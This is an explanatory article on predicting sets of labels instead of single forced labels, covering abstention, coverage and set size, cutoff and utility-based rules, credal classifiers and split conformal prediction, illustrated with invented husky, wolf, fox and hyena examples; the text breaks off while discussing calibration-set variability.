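# Predicting a set of labels instead of one when inputs are ambiguous or unlike the training data

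## Why a single forced label can misstate what is known

Classification is the machine-learning task of sorting inputs, such as photographs or sentences, into a fixed list of categories, called labels. Engineers train a classifier on examples that people have already labelled, then run it on unlabelled inputs. Most classifiers first compute class probabilities, one number for each label, which together sum to one. They then pick the label with the highest probability and discard the rest. The result is a forced label, because the classifier has to return exactly one label for every input.

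The usual aim in classification is to return a wrong label as rarely as possible. If the class probabilities are accurate, no rule does this better than picking the most probable class. This works very well on easy problems. Chzhen, Denis and colleagues (2021) report in *Set-valued classification* that the best models of the time mislabeled under 1% of images in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and around 20% in ImageNet, a far more varied collection of photographs. They attribute the higher figure more to the images than to poor classifiers. Some images show several objects, while others have an obstructed view or are so noisy that even a human expert could not name the class.

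A set-valued predictor keeps more of the first step's output. It returns a prediction set, which is a subset of the labels and may contain one label, several or none.

### Four invented pictures

Suppose a classifier has four labels, husky, wolf, coyote and fox, and receives four pictures. Everything in the table is invented.

| Input | What the picture shows | husky | wolf | coyote | fox | Forced label |
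|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | a clear husky | 0.94 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | husky |
| B | one animal, a husky or a wolf | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.06 | 0.02 | husky |
| C | a husky and a fox together | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.48 | husky |
| D | a hyena | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.01 | wolf |

For A, the forced label is right and omits nothing important. B gets the same label, even though "husky" is only 0.04 more probable than "wolf". If the probabilities are accurate, about 48 of a hundred pictures like B would show huskies and about 44 would show wolves, so the label "husky" would be wrong about 52 times.

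The classifier labels C "husky" as well. The label is true, since there is a husky in the picture, but it omits the fox. The class probabilities cannot show that both animals are present either. They must sum to one, so husky and fox cannot both score near one, even though both are plainly visible.

D is the worst of the four. No label on the list is true of a hyena, and the forced label is "wolf" at 0.95, a higher probability than the clear husky received. (Training only teaches a classifier to divide inputs among the labels it has, so nothing obliges the numbers to drop for a stranger.)

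In B, one label is true, but the picture does not show which. In C, two labels are true, and in D, none is. A sharper photograph might settle B but would not help with C, where it makes sense to report both animals. D needs a new label or a person to look at it. Someone who receives only the labels "husky", "husky", "husky" and "wolf" cannot tell which response each picture needs.

An old remedy is to let the classifier abstain from naming a label. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, trace work on abstention back to 1970 and separate two reasons for it. The first is ambiguity, where the model cannot recover the right relation between input and label in some region, either because the classes overlap there (as in B) or because the chosen type of model is too simple. More training data may not fix either problem. The second is novelty, where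 an input is too unlike the training examples (as in D).

Classifiers that abstain usually do so when the largest class probability falls below a cutoff. With a cutoff of 0.60, the classifier would decline to label B and C but still label A and D. Raising the cutoff does not help, because any value high enough to reject D, at 0.95, would also reject A, at 0.94. Abstaining on B also discards the useful information that the animal is very probably a husky or a wolf, not a fox.

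### Prediction sets, coverage and set size

If the predictor instead returns every label with a probability of at least 0.40 (a cutoff picked only for illustration), A gets {husky}, B gets {husky, wolf}, C gets {husky, fox} and D gets {wolf}. This improves the results for B and C but not for D.

Two quantities describe how good such sets are. Coverage is the share of inputs whose set contains the true label, and set size is the number of labels in the set, usually averaged over inputs. Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, write the usual requirement on coverage as

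P[y ∈ C(x)] ≥ 1 − α,

where x is the input, y its true label, C(x) the prediction set, and α the error rate, the share of inputs for which the set may miss the true label. With α = 0.1 the sets must contain the true label at least nine times in ten. This is an average over all inputs. It promises nothing for pictures like B in particular, and a predictor could meet it while doing badly on exactly those.

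A predictor that names every label every time always covers the true one, as *Partial-Label Learning with Conformal Candidate Cleaning* (2025) notes, but it is useless. Sadinle, Lei and Wasserman (2016), in *Least Ambiguous Set-Valued Classifiers with Bounded Error Levels*, therefore look for the smallest average set size at a given coverage. In the invented example, the average size is 1.5. D is again the exception, because the formula assumes that y is on the list, and even the full list of four labels does not include hyena.

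Cresswell and colleagues ran an image classifier on 20 classes from ObjectNet, a collection of common objects photographed from deliberately awkward viewpoints. The most probable label was correct for 83.3% of the pictures. Prediction sets with an average of 1.68 labels contained the correct label for 94.1%. Top-3 sets, which always contain the three most probable labels, included the correct one for 95.0%, a gain of less than one percentage point with nearly twice as many labels.

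### Where the idea comes from

Chzhen and colleagues credit the idea of a set-valued classifier to E. Grycko, whose paper on it appeared in *Information and Classification* (1993). Abstention, or declining to answer, is an older idea that can also be expressed as a set of labels. Sadinle and colleagues treat it as returning every label, while Chzhen and colleagues treat it as returning either an empty set or any set with more than one label.

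Cresswell and colleagues argue for predicting sets of labels because a rule that allows only one output is too restrictive. In many tasks, each input is assumed to have one true label, but real inputs may contain elements of several classes, and others may be out-of-distribution, meaning they come from a different distribution than the training data. Any single class would misrepresent what is known about these inputs.

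This is a persuasive criticism of forced labels, but a weaker argument for the standard kind of prediction set, because the coverage formula doesn't properly describe either of its two cases, C and D. The formula assumes one true label y, but C has two. The guarantee also requires exchangeability, the assumption that reordering the calibration data (held-out labelled examples used to set the cutoff) and the test data together would not change their joint probability. Hyenas that appear only after calibration, as in D, violate this assumption. Sadinle and colleagues instead argue from inputs like B, which the formula does fit, and explicitly state that each of their inputs belongs to exactly one class.

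### "One of these" and "all of these"

The sets for B and C, {husky, wolf} and {husky, fox}, are written the same way, but the first should be read as "one of these" and the second as "all of these".

In *Statistical reasoning with set-valued information*, Couso and Dubois (2014) call a set epistemic if it lists the candidates for a single unknown value. Their example is an interval of possible dates for a president's birth. They call a set ontic if the set is itself the value, as with the languages a person speaks. They find the same distinction in earlier work by Zadeh, who contrasted the set of a person's sisters with the unknown identity of a person's only sister.

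Their account suggests a practical test for whether a set is epistemic. An epistemic set describes a state of knowledge, so it is likely to change as information comes in. For example, a DNA sample would cut B down to one label, whereas no further evidence about C would remove "fox" from its set.

Counts also depend on how the sets are read. Take another invented case, a collection of 100 pictures for which a predictor has returned {husky} 60 times, {husky, wolf} 30 times and {wolf} 10 times, and assume that all the sets are correct. Then 90 pictures show a husky if the sets mean "all of these" (the ontic reading), but anywhere from 60 to 90 do if they mean "one of these" (the epistemic reading). Couso and Dubois give the general form. For ontic sets, one adds up the probabilities of all the sets that contain the label. For epistemic sets, the sets that lie wholly inside the event in question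 give a lower bound on its probability, and the sets that overlap it give an upper bound. Some calculations don't depend on the reading. Schollmeyer (2019), in *A Short Note on the Equivalence of the Ontic and the Epistemic*, describes a way of ranking distributions of interval-valued data in which both readings lead to exactly the same results.

How to read a set of several labels depends on the data used to train the predictor. Chzhen and colleagues, who note that the two readings are often confused, explain that if every training example carries one label, the task is ordinary classification and the set means "one of these". The task is multi-label classification when every example carries a set of labels, and each label then has its own probability of being present, so the probabilities need not sum to one. A multi-label classifier might give picture C 0.97 for husky and 0.95 for fox,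 and picture B 0.52 for husky and 0.47 for wolf (invented numbers again), which would make the difference between the pictures clear. A classifier trained on single labels produces near-ties for both. Its set for C then formally means that either husky or fox is the true label, and a user who takes this literally will try to work out which animal to rule out.

Treating the two tasks as one can also go wrong in the calculation. *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty* (2026), a paper on language models, groups multi-label classification with prediction sets. Its example is the question of which ocean borders the USA, with the answer {Pacific, Atlantic}, an "all of these" set. The method counts each label wrongly included or wrongly left out as a mistake, so the best set keeps every label whose probability of belonging is at least one half. That rule is sensible for the ocean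 question, but for B, where exactly one label is true, it returns an empty set, because husky has a probability of 0.48 and wolf 0.44. The empty set has an expected 1.00 mistakes, compared with 1.04 for {husky} and 1.16 for {husky, wolf}, but it is no use to somebody who wants to know what the animal might be.

### What an empty set means

An empty set can suggest "none of these", which would be the right output for D, only if the true label may lie outside the list of possibilities. If the list is complete, an empty set is logically invalid, as *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) explains. *Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) takes roughly the "none of these" view for problems with two labels, treating an empty set as a sign of novelty and a set holding both labels as a sign of ambiguity.

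D shows that the hint of an empty set may not appear for an unfamiliar input. The hyena is unlike the training data, but its set is {wolf}. A cutoff high enough to empty that set would also empty the set for the clear husky.

A predictor can also return an empty set for an input that is not novel. Sadinle and colleagues give an example with three overlapping classes in which every input belongs to one of the three. When they allow an error rate α of 20% in each class, the best predictor returns empty sets over a whole region. At 10% the region is smaller and some inputs get more than one label. At 5% no input gets an empty set, and more inputs get multiple labels. The same input can thus go from an empty set to a filled one when someone chooses a lower α. Sadinle and colleagues attribute empty sets to anomalies that fit no class, but also to high allowed error rates and well-separated classes.

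### The objection that a label is only an answer

One might argue that a forced label is only an answer and was never meant to report confidence. On this view, any fault lies with the reader who takes "husky" to mean "certainly a husky".

When an action requires one label and all mistakes are equally bad, the most probable label is the right one to return, and the class probabilities remain available. The case for a single label is even stronger for C. *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) studies tasks in which an input has a set of correct labels, and counts a prediction as valid if it names any one of them. By that standard, "husky" is correct for C. Whether the standard is right depends on the use. It is good enough for finding a picture of a husky, but it would make a count of foxes unreliable.

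The defence fails when the label is stored without its probabilities, for example when a wildlife camera logs one word per picture and somebody reads the log a month later without the pictures. Cresswell and colleagues cite psychological work showing that people who are unsure of an answer signal their doubt and offer alternatives. A reader used to that convention may well take an unhedged answer for a confident one. Their trial did not test this inference, because participants received either no help or a prediction set, never a single forced label. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues make the more modest claim that users of a model that always predicts do not know whether to trust a given prediction. Even a reader who is not overconfident is badly served by the log, because the entries for A, B and D look equally reliable.

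Printing the probabilities next to the label works for B, arguably better than a set does, because the set {husky, wolf} doesn't show which label is more probable or by how much. But as Cresswell and colleagues note, the outputs of modern neural networks are not reliable probabilities unless somebody calibrates them, so a label given 0.48 need not be right 48% of the time. For the hyena, the printed number would be 0.95, which would probably remove any doubts a reader had about "wolf".

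## Choosing which labels go into the set

Every rule for choosing the labels in a prediction set trades off the risk of missing the true label against the size of the set. How many extra labels are worth including to avoid one miss depends on what the set is for. Even perfect class probabilities would not determine this number, because they give only the chance that each label is true.

We assume for now that the probabilities are right. Chzhen and colleagues describe most of the known rules using two quantities, error and set size. For a single picture, the error is the combined probability of the labels left out of the set. Both quantities can also be averaged over all pictures. A builder can limit one quantity, either on average or for every picture, and minimize the other. Alternatively, the builder can penalize each label included in the set. Chzhen and colleagues hold that none of these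 formulations is best in general.

To see how they differ, suppose half of all pictures are like A, the clear husky, and half are like B, which could be a husky or a wolf. The class probabilities for husky, wolf, coyote and fox, in that order, were 0.94, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01 for A, and 0.48, 0.44, 0.06 and 0.02 for B.

| Rule | Set for A | Set for B | Average error | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
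| One label for every picture | {husky} | {husky} | 29% | 1 |
| Price of 0.10 per label, or average error of at most 10%, or average size of at most 1.5 | {husky} | {husky, wolf} | 7% | 1.5 |
| Two labels for every picture | {husky, wolf} | {husky, wolf} | 5.5% | 2 |
| Average error of at most 5%, or average size of at most 2 | {husky} | {husky, wolf, coyote} | 4% | 2 |
| Error of at most 5% for every picture | {husky, wolf} | {husky, wolf, coyote} | 2.5% | 2.5 |

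### A price for each label

Let a missed true label cost 1 and each label in the set cost λ. The expected cost for one picture is then

1 − (sum of the probabilities of the labels in the set) + λ × (number of labels in the set).

Adding a label reduces the error by that label's probability and adds a penalty of λ. The label therefore belongs in the set when its probability is at least λ, whatever else the set contains. At λ = 0.10, the set for A is {husky} and the set for B is {husky, wolf}. Any λ above 0.06 and up to 0.44 gives the same two sets. Above 0.48, the set for B is empty.

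Chzhen and colleagues count assigning a fixed penalty to each label in the set among the earliest formulations, and credit it to T. M. Ha, who published it in 1996 as class-selective rejection. It suits cases where the penalties for including a label and for missing the true one are known in the same unit, for example when each label in the set triggers a laboratory test. A penalty of 0.10 per label means that ten labels count as much as one miss. But Chzhen and colleagues point out that a suitable penalty is hard to choose in advance, because it is unclear what error rate or set size will result. For example, someone told to miss at most one true label in twenty cannot work out the penalty from that instruction.

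### Limits on the average

A user can limit the average error directly and ask for the smallest sets that stay within that limit. Sadinle and colleagues call these rules least ambiguous classifiers and derive them from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result about statistical tests.

The argument resembles shopping on a budget. Treat each combination of a picture x and a label y as an item that may or may not go into the basket. Including it raises coverage by p(x, y), the joint probability of the picture and the label. It raises the average set size by p(x), the probability of the picture. The cheapest way to reach a coverage of 1 − α is to take the items with the highest ratio of gain to cost until coverage is high enough. That ratio, p(x, y) / p(x), is p(y | x), which is just the class probability. The best rule is therefore a single cutoff for all pictures and labels,

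H(x) = {y : p(y | x) ≥ t},

where t is the value that the true label's probability falls below for a share α of inputs.

In the example, the items in order are husky for A (0.94), husky for B (0.48), wolf for B (0.44), coyote for B (0.06) and wolf for A (0.03). The first three give 93% coverage, enough for a limit of 10% on the average error. For a limit of 5%, "coyote" must join the set for B. The average error falls below both limits only because the example has two kinds of picture. With a smooth spread of probabilities, it would equal the limit.

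Limiting the average size leads to the same kind of rule. Chzhen and colleagues set the cutoff at the point where the average number of labels above it equals the allowed size. Price, average error and average size therefore all produce one family of sets, and the builder's choice is only about which number to fix. An average error limit fits uses such as medical diagnosis or aeronautics, which Chzhen and colleagues give as fields where a wrong prediction costs too much to tolerate. An average size limit fits a team that can check only so many candidate labels a day. (Estimating its cutoff requires only unlabelled pictures, because the size of a set does not depend on which label is true.)

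A low average error can hide a high error for a rare class. Sadinle and colleagues give an example with two overlapping classes, one of which accounts for 95% of inputs. Each class follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the two centres are 2 apart. For an overall coverage of 95%, the coverage of the best single cutoff works out to about 99% for the common class and 24% for the rare one. If the rare class were a disease, the predicted set would omit it for about 76% of the people who have it.

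To fix this, they choose an error limit for each class and give each class its own cutoff, set so that the class just reaches the coverage that limit requires. They prove that this gives the smallest average set under those limits. It also minimises, for every label, the chance of attaching it to inputs of other classes. Protecting the rare class in this way generally makes the sets larger than a single cutoff would need for the same overall coverage.

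Cutoffs of either kind can leave some inputs with no label. When every input needs at least one, Sadinle and colleagues offer two repairs. The first fills each empty set with the label chosen by an ordinary single-label classifier. The average set size is then above the smallest achievable average by at most the share of inputs that had empty sets. The second gradually lowers the class cutoffs, adding as few labels as possible at each step, until no set is empty. They recommend the second repair when finding ambiguous inputs matters, because the first can hide an input's ambiguity by giving it a single label.

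### Limits on every input

A top-k set contains k labels for every picture. For a given k, the error is lowest when these are the k most probable labels. Choosing them requires ranking the labels correctly but not estimating their probabilities accurately. The fixed size suits a screen or form with a set number of slots. The official ImageNet competition scored classifiers on five labels per picture.

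The weakness of top-k is that it gives the clear husky as many labels as the ambiguous picture. In the table, giving every picture two labels misses 5.5% of true labels, while a cutoff with the same average size misses 4%. The cutoff drops "wolf" from A, where its probability is 0.03, and adds "coyote" to B, where its probability is 0.06. The cutoff can never do worse on average, because top-k sets also satisfy a limit of k on the average size. Chzhen and colleagues compared the two on MNIST, ImageNet and PlantCLEF2015, a collection of plant photographs. The cutoff made fewer errors on all three, by margins that varied between collections.

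Most people would probably prefer a limit on the error for every input. A patient gains little from a low average error if the errors fall mostly on patients like her. The best rule is to add labels from the most probable down until their probabilities sum to at least 1 − ε, where ε is the error allowed for each input. With ε = 5%, A needs "wolf" as well as "husky", because "husky" alone has a probability of 0.94, and B needs three labels.

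In the table, a 5% error limit for every input requires 2.5 labels on average, while a 5% limit on the average error requires only 2, because it accepts an error of 6% for A when B's error is only 2%. The difference can be far greater on real images. Chzhen and colleagues found that a very low error limit for every input gave sets averaging fewer than two labels on MNIST but far more than ten on ImageNet. On ImageNet, these sets also produced more errors than plain top-k sets of the same average size.

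It is also hard to know whether the limit holds. A photograph normally appears in the test data once, with one true label, so a tester can see whether the predicted set contains that label but can't measure an error rate for that photograph. Chzhen and colleagues therefore measured the error rate within each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, which is a weaker check. Sets based on the raw probabilities from ResNet-152, an existing neural network, exceeded the limit. Correcting the probabilities with extra data helped a great deal but did not fix the problem completely. When they also aimed for a stricter limit than the one they wanted, about 90% of the classes met the original limit.

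Their PlantCLEF2015 result was odder. Applying the limit to every input produced smaller sets than applying the same limit on average. That could not happen if both limits held, since a rule that respects the limit for every input also respects it on average. Chzhen and colleagues suggest that the models could not estimate the class probabilities accurately. The limit for every input depends on those probabilities more than any other formulation does, so despite its attractive guarantee, it is probably a poor choice for a builder without well-checked probabilities.

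### Combining limits

Some uses call for a limit on both the maximum and the average number of labels. For example, a form may have room for five labels per picture, while the team behind it can handle only two on average. Chzhen and colleagues address this by applying a probability cutoff and then keeping at most the k most probable labels. They adjust the cutoff to allow for the cap.

A cap on set size can also conflict with a limit on errors. Top-k sets miss the fewest true labels of any sets with at most k labels, so if they miss more than the builder allows, no rule with that cap can meet the error limit. In the ObjectNet experiment of Cresswell and colleagues, the top-3 sets missed 5.0% of true labels, so no rule using that classifier's ranking could keep the sets to three labels and miss less than 5%.

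To meet both an average error limit and a looser limit for every input, the set should include any label that passes either the cutoff or the test for the single input. The published proof by Chzhen and colleagues keeps only the labels that pass both, which appears to be a slip. Under that formula, if nearly all pictures were easy, a cutoff above 0.44 could satisfy the average limit but leave B with only "husky", with an error of 52%, whatever limit the builder had set for each input.

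### Scoring a set by its usefulness

All of these rules except the price require a limit on error or size. Mortier, Wydmuch and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Set-Valued Prediction in Multi-Class Classification*, start instead from a utility, a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how useful a set turns out to be. A set that misses the true label earns 0. A set that contains it earns g(s), which depends only on the number of labels s and normally falls as s grows. The best set is the one with the highest expected utility,

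g(s) × (sum of the probabilities of the labels in the set).

With K labels there are 2^K − 1 non-empty sets, which is 15 for four labels and far too many to check for a thousand. But all sets of size s have the same g(s), so the best of them is the one with the largest total probability, which contains the s most probable labels. This leaves one candidate for each size, or K in all. For B, the four candidates are {husky}, {husky, wolf}, {husky, wolf, coyote} and the full list.

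For many utilities, the search can end even sooner. Mortier and colleagues prove that if g decreases and 1/g(s) grows by steps that never shrink, the expected utility keeps falling once it starts to fall as labels are added. A program can then add labels one at a time and stop at the first drop. Stopping early matters for problems with many classes, such as their largest, which had more than 12,000. For problems this large, they also use fast search methods to find the top few labels without computing a probability for every class.

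The simplest choice is g(s) = 1/s, so a pair containing the correct label scores half as much as a correct single label. The table below includes two more generous utilities, usually called u65 and u80.

| Set for B | Chance of containing the true label | 1/s | u65 | u80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {husky} | 0.48 | 0.480 | 0.480 | 0.480 |
| {husky, wolf} | 0.92 | 0.460 | 0.598 | 0.736 |
| {husky, wolf, coyote} | 0.98 | 0.327 | 0.457 | 0.588 |
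| all four labels | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.363 | 0.475 |

With 1/s, the single label wins, as it would for any picture, because a set's expected utility is the average of its labels' probabilities, and an average is never higher than its largest member. A set can at best tie with the top label, as in Mortier and colleagues' example of ten labels that each have a probability of 0.1. Naming all ten earns 0.1 for certain, and naming one earns 1 with a probability of 0.1, so the expected utility is the same. A label drawn at random from a correct set of ten would also be right one time in ten, so under 1/s a set scores the same as a random guess from it, with no credit for admitting doubt.

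A utility that favours sets must pay more than 1/s for them. The formulas behind the other two columns are

u65: g(s) = 1.6/s − 0.6/s²

u80: g(s) = 2.2/s − 1.2/s²

and the names come from the 0.65 and 0.80 that a correct pair earns. Mortier and colleagues attribute this family of formulas to Zaffalon and colleagues (2012). Under both, the best set for B is {husky, wolf}. For the ten equally likely labels, naming all ten now earns 0.154 under u65 and 0.208 under u80, compared with 0.1 for a single label.

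With a penalty per label, the choice to add a second label depends only on that label's own probability, whereas under u65 and u80 it depends on how that probability compares with the top label's. A pair beats a single label under u65 when the second label is more than about 54% as probable as the first, and under u80 when it is more than 25% as probable. The second label is 92% as probable as the first for B, so a pair beats a single label under both utilities, but only 3% as probable for A, which keeps its one label under both.

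Mortier and colleagues criticise cutoffs because a slight change in the cutoff can change the size of the set considerably. This is true, but a slight change in the probabilities can also change the size of their own sets. Under u80, the second label enters the set when its probability passes a quarter of the first's.

A stronger objection, from Sadinle and colleagues, is that the weights in such scoring schemes lack a direct practical meaning and are hard for practitioners to choose. It is easier to explain to a hospital that the sets will miss the correct diagnosis in one case in twenty than that a pair containing it is worth 0.65 of a correct single diagnosis. Choosing sets by utility always gives at least one label and leaves out further labels that would add little, but it doesn't guarantee an error rate.

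Mortier and colleagues illustrate how the choice of utility affects the predicted set. They used the F-measure, g(s) = (1 + β²)/(β² + s), where s is the number of labels in the set and a higher β reduces the penalty for large sets. For a badly written 2 from MNIST, β = 1 gave {9, 3}, which misses the true digit. Raising β to 2 gave {9, 3, 2}, and β = 5 gave a set of six digits. A clear 8 got a single label at all three values of β.

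In their larger comparison, on image and text collections, always naming the single most probable label generally did very well when scored by u65, u80 or the F-measure with β = 1. Always naming three or five labels often did much better than naming one, but only with β = 5, which penalizes large sets much less. The case for returning sets therefore depends heavily on how much a pair or triple containing the right label is worth to the user, and a builder should settle that before choosing a formula.

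### Abstention as a special case

Chow's classic rule for abstaining, published in 1970 in *On optimum error and reject trade-off*, is a special case of the utility framework. It applies when the only permitted sets are single labels and the full list, which stands for "no answer". A single label has utility 1 if correct and 0 if wrong, so the best one has an expected utility equal to the highest class probability. The full list always contains the true label and has utility 1 − c, where c is the penalty for abstaining. The classifier should therefore abstain when its highest class probability is below 1 − c. The earlier example's cutoff of 0.60 corresponds to a penalty of 0.4.

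Mortier and colleagues note that the penalty has to be smaller than 1 − 1/K, where K is the number of labels. With four labels, the highest probability is always at least 0.25, so a classifier with a penalty above 0.75 would never abstain.

They also extend the rule to sets of every size by letting the penalty grow with the number of labels. In the simplest version, it grows in equal steps from 0 for one label to c for the full list. With c = 0.4, a pair containing the correct label has a utility of about 0.87, and {husky, wolf} has an expected utility of 0.80. Both options under Chow's rule have lower expected utility: 0.60 for abstaining and 0.48 for predicting "husky".

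### When the probabilities are themselves in doubt

The discussion so far assumes that the class probabilities are known. In practice a model estimates them, and it may have seen too few similar pictures to estimate them well. Mortier and colleagues acknowledge that their sets do not reflect this uncertainty in the estimates, because they compute the sets from a single estimated distribution.

A credal classifier instead starts from a set of probability distributions, all compatible with what the model has learned. A common rule drops a label only if some other label is more probable under every distribution in the set. Suppose one distribution gives input B a probability of 0.60 for husky and 0.32 for wolf, while another gives 0.36 and 0.56. Neither label is more probable under both, so the classifier returns {husky, wolf}. If both distributions gave 0.48 for husky and 0.44 for wolf, the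 classifier would return {husky} alone, because husky would be more probable under both.

The two distributions average to 0.48 and 0.44 in both cases, so a rule that uses only the average gives the same result for both. The credal classifier's {husky} doesn't show that the top two labels were nearly tied, because its sets grow when the distributions disagree about which label is ahead, and here they all agree. Showing both kinds of doubt requires a rule that combines a set of distributions with a utility such as u65 or u80.

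Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Compact set-valued deep ensembling in multi-class classification*, also start with many distributions but average them. An ensemble is a group of models that make predictions on the same input, and training many large networks to form one takes a lot of computation. Tran and colleagues instead train one network and vary it at prediction time, either by drawing its weights at random (a Bayesian neural network) or by randomly switching off some of its connections (Monte Carlo dropout). They run each test image through the network 100 times, merge the 100 distributions into one that is as close as possible to all of them, and then choose the set with the highest expected utility. Because they merge the distributions before choosing the set, their method is not a credal classifier.

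Their main addition is a utility that gives credit for near misses. In one of their examples, a drone photographs diseased plants and calls out a specialist for the species concerned. A wrong disease on the right species still brings the right specialist, so it deserves some reward. In the experiments they gave 1 for the true class, 0.25 for a wrong class from the same group and 0 for anything else. The utility of a set is the sum of these rewards over its labels, multiplied by

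g(s) = α/s − (α − 1)/s².

Here α sets how much credit larger sets get in the utility, and is not an error rate. If near misses get no credit, α = 1 gives 1/s, α = 1.6 gives u65 and α = 2.2 gives u80. At α = 3, a pair containing the true label would score as much as a correct single label.

With partial credit, the best set consists of the labels with the highest expected rewards rather than the highest probabilities. A label's expected reward is its own probability plus a quarter of the probabilities of the other classes in its group. The search stays short because there is still only one candidate set for each size. For one photograph of a cat, the network gave horse 0.39, ship 0.16 and cat 0.15. The ordinary utility chose {horse, ship}, but partial credit changed the set to {horse, cat} because the probabilities of the other animals counted partly towards "cat". Partial credit can also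 do harm. The dropout network gave airplane 0.48 for the same photograph, and partial credit shrank its set from {airplane, bird} to {airplane}, neither of which contains "cat".

Tran and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 (small photographs of animals and vehicles), Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and a collection of plant leaves with 39 classes. They trained and tested on clean images and on images with heavy artificial noise. Predicting sets instead of single labels raised the average utility on all three collections. The gain was largest where the single-label classifier was weak and very small where it was already good. The way they merged the 100 distributions made no significant difference.

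Part of that improvement was guaranteed, because Tran and colleagues prove that raising α can only add labels to a set, so the share of sets that contain the true label cannot fall. A higher α also increases the reward for each correct set. The more informative result is that the sets with several labels stayed small, averaging around two labels in the runs with clean training images.

The hardest test was giving noisy images to a network trained on clean ones. Single-label accuracy dropped by almost 60% on CIFAR-10 and the plant leaves. Predicting sets recovered some of the loss, but Tran and colleagues call the benefit limited when test images differ this much from the training images. They suggest working with sets of probabilities instead, as credal classifiers do. Training on noisy images helped more directly, since the network then did almost equally well on clean and noisy test images.

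## Setting the threshold so that the set contains the true label at a chosen rate

Most of the rules in the previous section need accurate class probabilities, which neural networks do not reliably provide. Networks usually compute these probabilities with softmax, a function that converts any list of numbers into positive numbers that sum to 1. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) note in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* that the results are not guaranteed to be accurate, since the network may have overfitted by partly memorising its training examples.

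Suppose a classifier gives its top label a probability of 0.95 on every picture but is right on only 80% of them. A rule that adds labels until their probabilities total at least 0.90 would return one label each time and miss the true label on 20% of pictures, twice the intended rate.

Conformal prediction uses the model's uncorrected probabilities only to rank how well labels fit the input. It then uses held-out labelled examples to find how far down the ranking a set must reach to include the true label at the chosen rate.

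### Split conformal prediction step by step

In split conformal prediction, the most common version, the builder holds back some labelled examples from training to form a calibration set, because a model usually fits its training examples better than new ones (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024, *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*). A threshold based on training examples would probably be too strict and leave out too many true labels.

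The builder then runs the trained classifier on each calibration example and gives the true label a nonconformity score, which is higher the worse the label fits. The simplest score is one minus the label's class probability. For a picture of a husky, the score is 0.06 if the classifier gives "husky" a probability of 0.94, and 0.90 if it gives 0.10.

Next, the builder sorts the n calibration scores from smallest to largest and takes the one at position

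⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where α is the error rate and the brackets mean rounding up. This score is the threshold q. The prediction set for a new input x contains every label whose own score is at or below it:

C(x) = {y : s(x, y) ≤ q}.

Suppose there are 19 calibration pictures and the error rate is 0.1. The pictures have the invented scores 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.05, 0.06, 0.08, 0.09, 0.11, 0.14, 0.17, 0.21, 0.25, 0.30, 0.36, 0.41, 0.47, 0.52, 0.58 and 0.83. Since (19 + 1) × (1 − 0.1) = 18, the threshold is the 18th smallest score, 0.58. The set therefore includes every label with a probability of at least 1 − 0.58 = 0.42.

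For the four pictures from the first section, this threshold gives {husky} for A, {husky, wolf} for B and {husky, fox} for C. D, the hyena, gets {wolf}, which is wrong but looks certain because the set has only one label.

Testing each label separately gives the same sets. Each test takes the number of calibration scores at least as high as the label's own score, adds one, and divides by n + 1. Angelopoulos and colleagues call the result a conformal p-value and prove that the set contains exactly the labels whose p-value is above α. For B, the p-values are 0.20 for husky, 0.15 for wolf, and 0.05 for both coyote and fox. For the hyena, "wolf" has a p-value of 0.85, because only three of the 19 calibration pictures fit their true labels better. Calibration cannot detect this mistake because the test uses only the score, which indicates a very close fit.

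### Why the guarantee holds

The new picture's true label also has a score, even though nobody knows that label yet. That makes 20 scores, and we assume that no two are equal. If the 20 pictures are exchangeable, the new score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the sorted list.

The true label is in the set if its score is no higher than the 18th smallest calibration score. This happens exactly when the new score is among the 18 smallest of all 20, so the probability is 18/20, or 90%. For any n large enough for position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ to exist,

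P[y ∈ C(x)] = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ / (n + 1) ≥ 1 − α.

Rounding up adds less than 1/(n + 1) to the coverage, so without ties the coverage is not much higher than the rate the builder chose. Ties can only raise the coverage.

The "+ 1" in the formula counts the new picture. With 19 calibration pictures it makes no difference, because 90% of 19 also rounds up to 18. With 20 pictures, the formula gives the 19th score. Leaving out the "+ 1" would give the 18th, and coverage would be 18/21, about 86%. With fewer than nine pictures, the formula gives a position beyond the end of the list, so the set must contain every label.

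The proof makes no assumption about the classifier, so the guarantee holds even for a terrible one, but the usefulness of the sets depends on the score. Angelopoulos and Bates give the extreme case of scores that are random noise. Each label, right or wrong, would then enter the set about 90% of the time. With four labels, the sets would contain 3.6 labels on average and give no information about the picture.

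Conversely, any method with valid coverage for all exchangeable data is a form of conformal prediction, with some score. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas, 2026) gives a new proof of this using the classical theory of statistical tests. A builder who wants valid coverage without assuming more than exchangeability therefore has to use conformal prediction, and the main decision left is which score to use.

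When the data are split, the calibration examples can't help train the classifier. Full conformal prediction uses every example for both training and calibration. It adds the new picture to the training data with a trial label, retrains the model, checks whether the trial label's score is unusually high, and repeats this for every label. With a thousand labels, that means training a thousand models for one picture, which is infeasible for a large network. Full conformal prediction is also less dependable once the training data are fixed. Angelopoulos and colleagues construct an artificial score for which, with probability close to α, the training data lead to sets that never contain the true label.

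### How much one calibration set can mislead

The 90% is an average over possible calibration sets as well as over new pictures. A builder has only one calibration set, and if it happens to contain few hard pictures, the threshold will be too low.

For independent examples without tied scores, the coverage that results from a given calibration set follows a known distribution, which Angelopoulos and Bates credit to Vladimir Vovk:

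Beta(n + 1 − l, l), where l is (n + 1)α rounded down.

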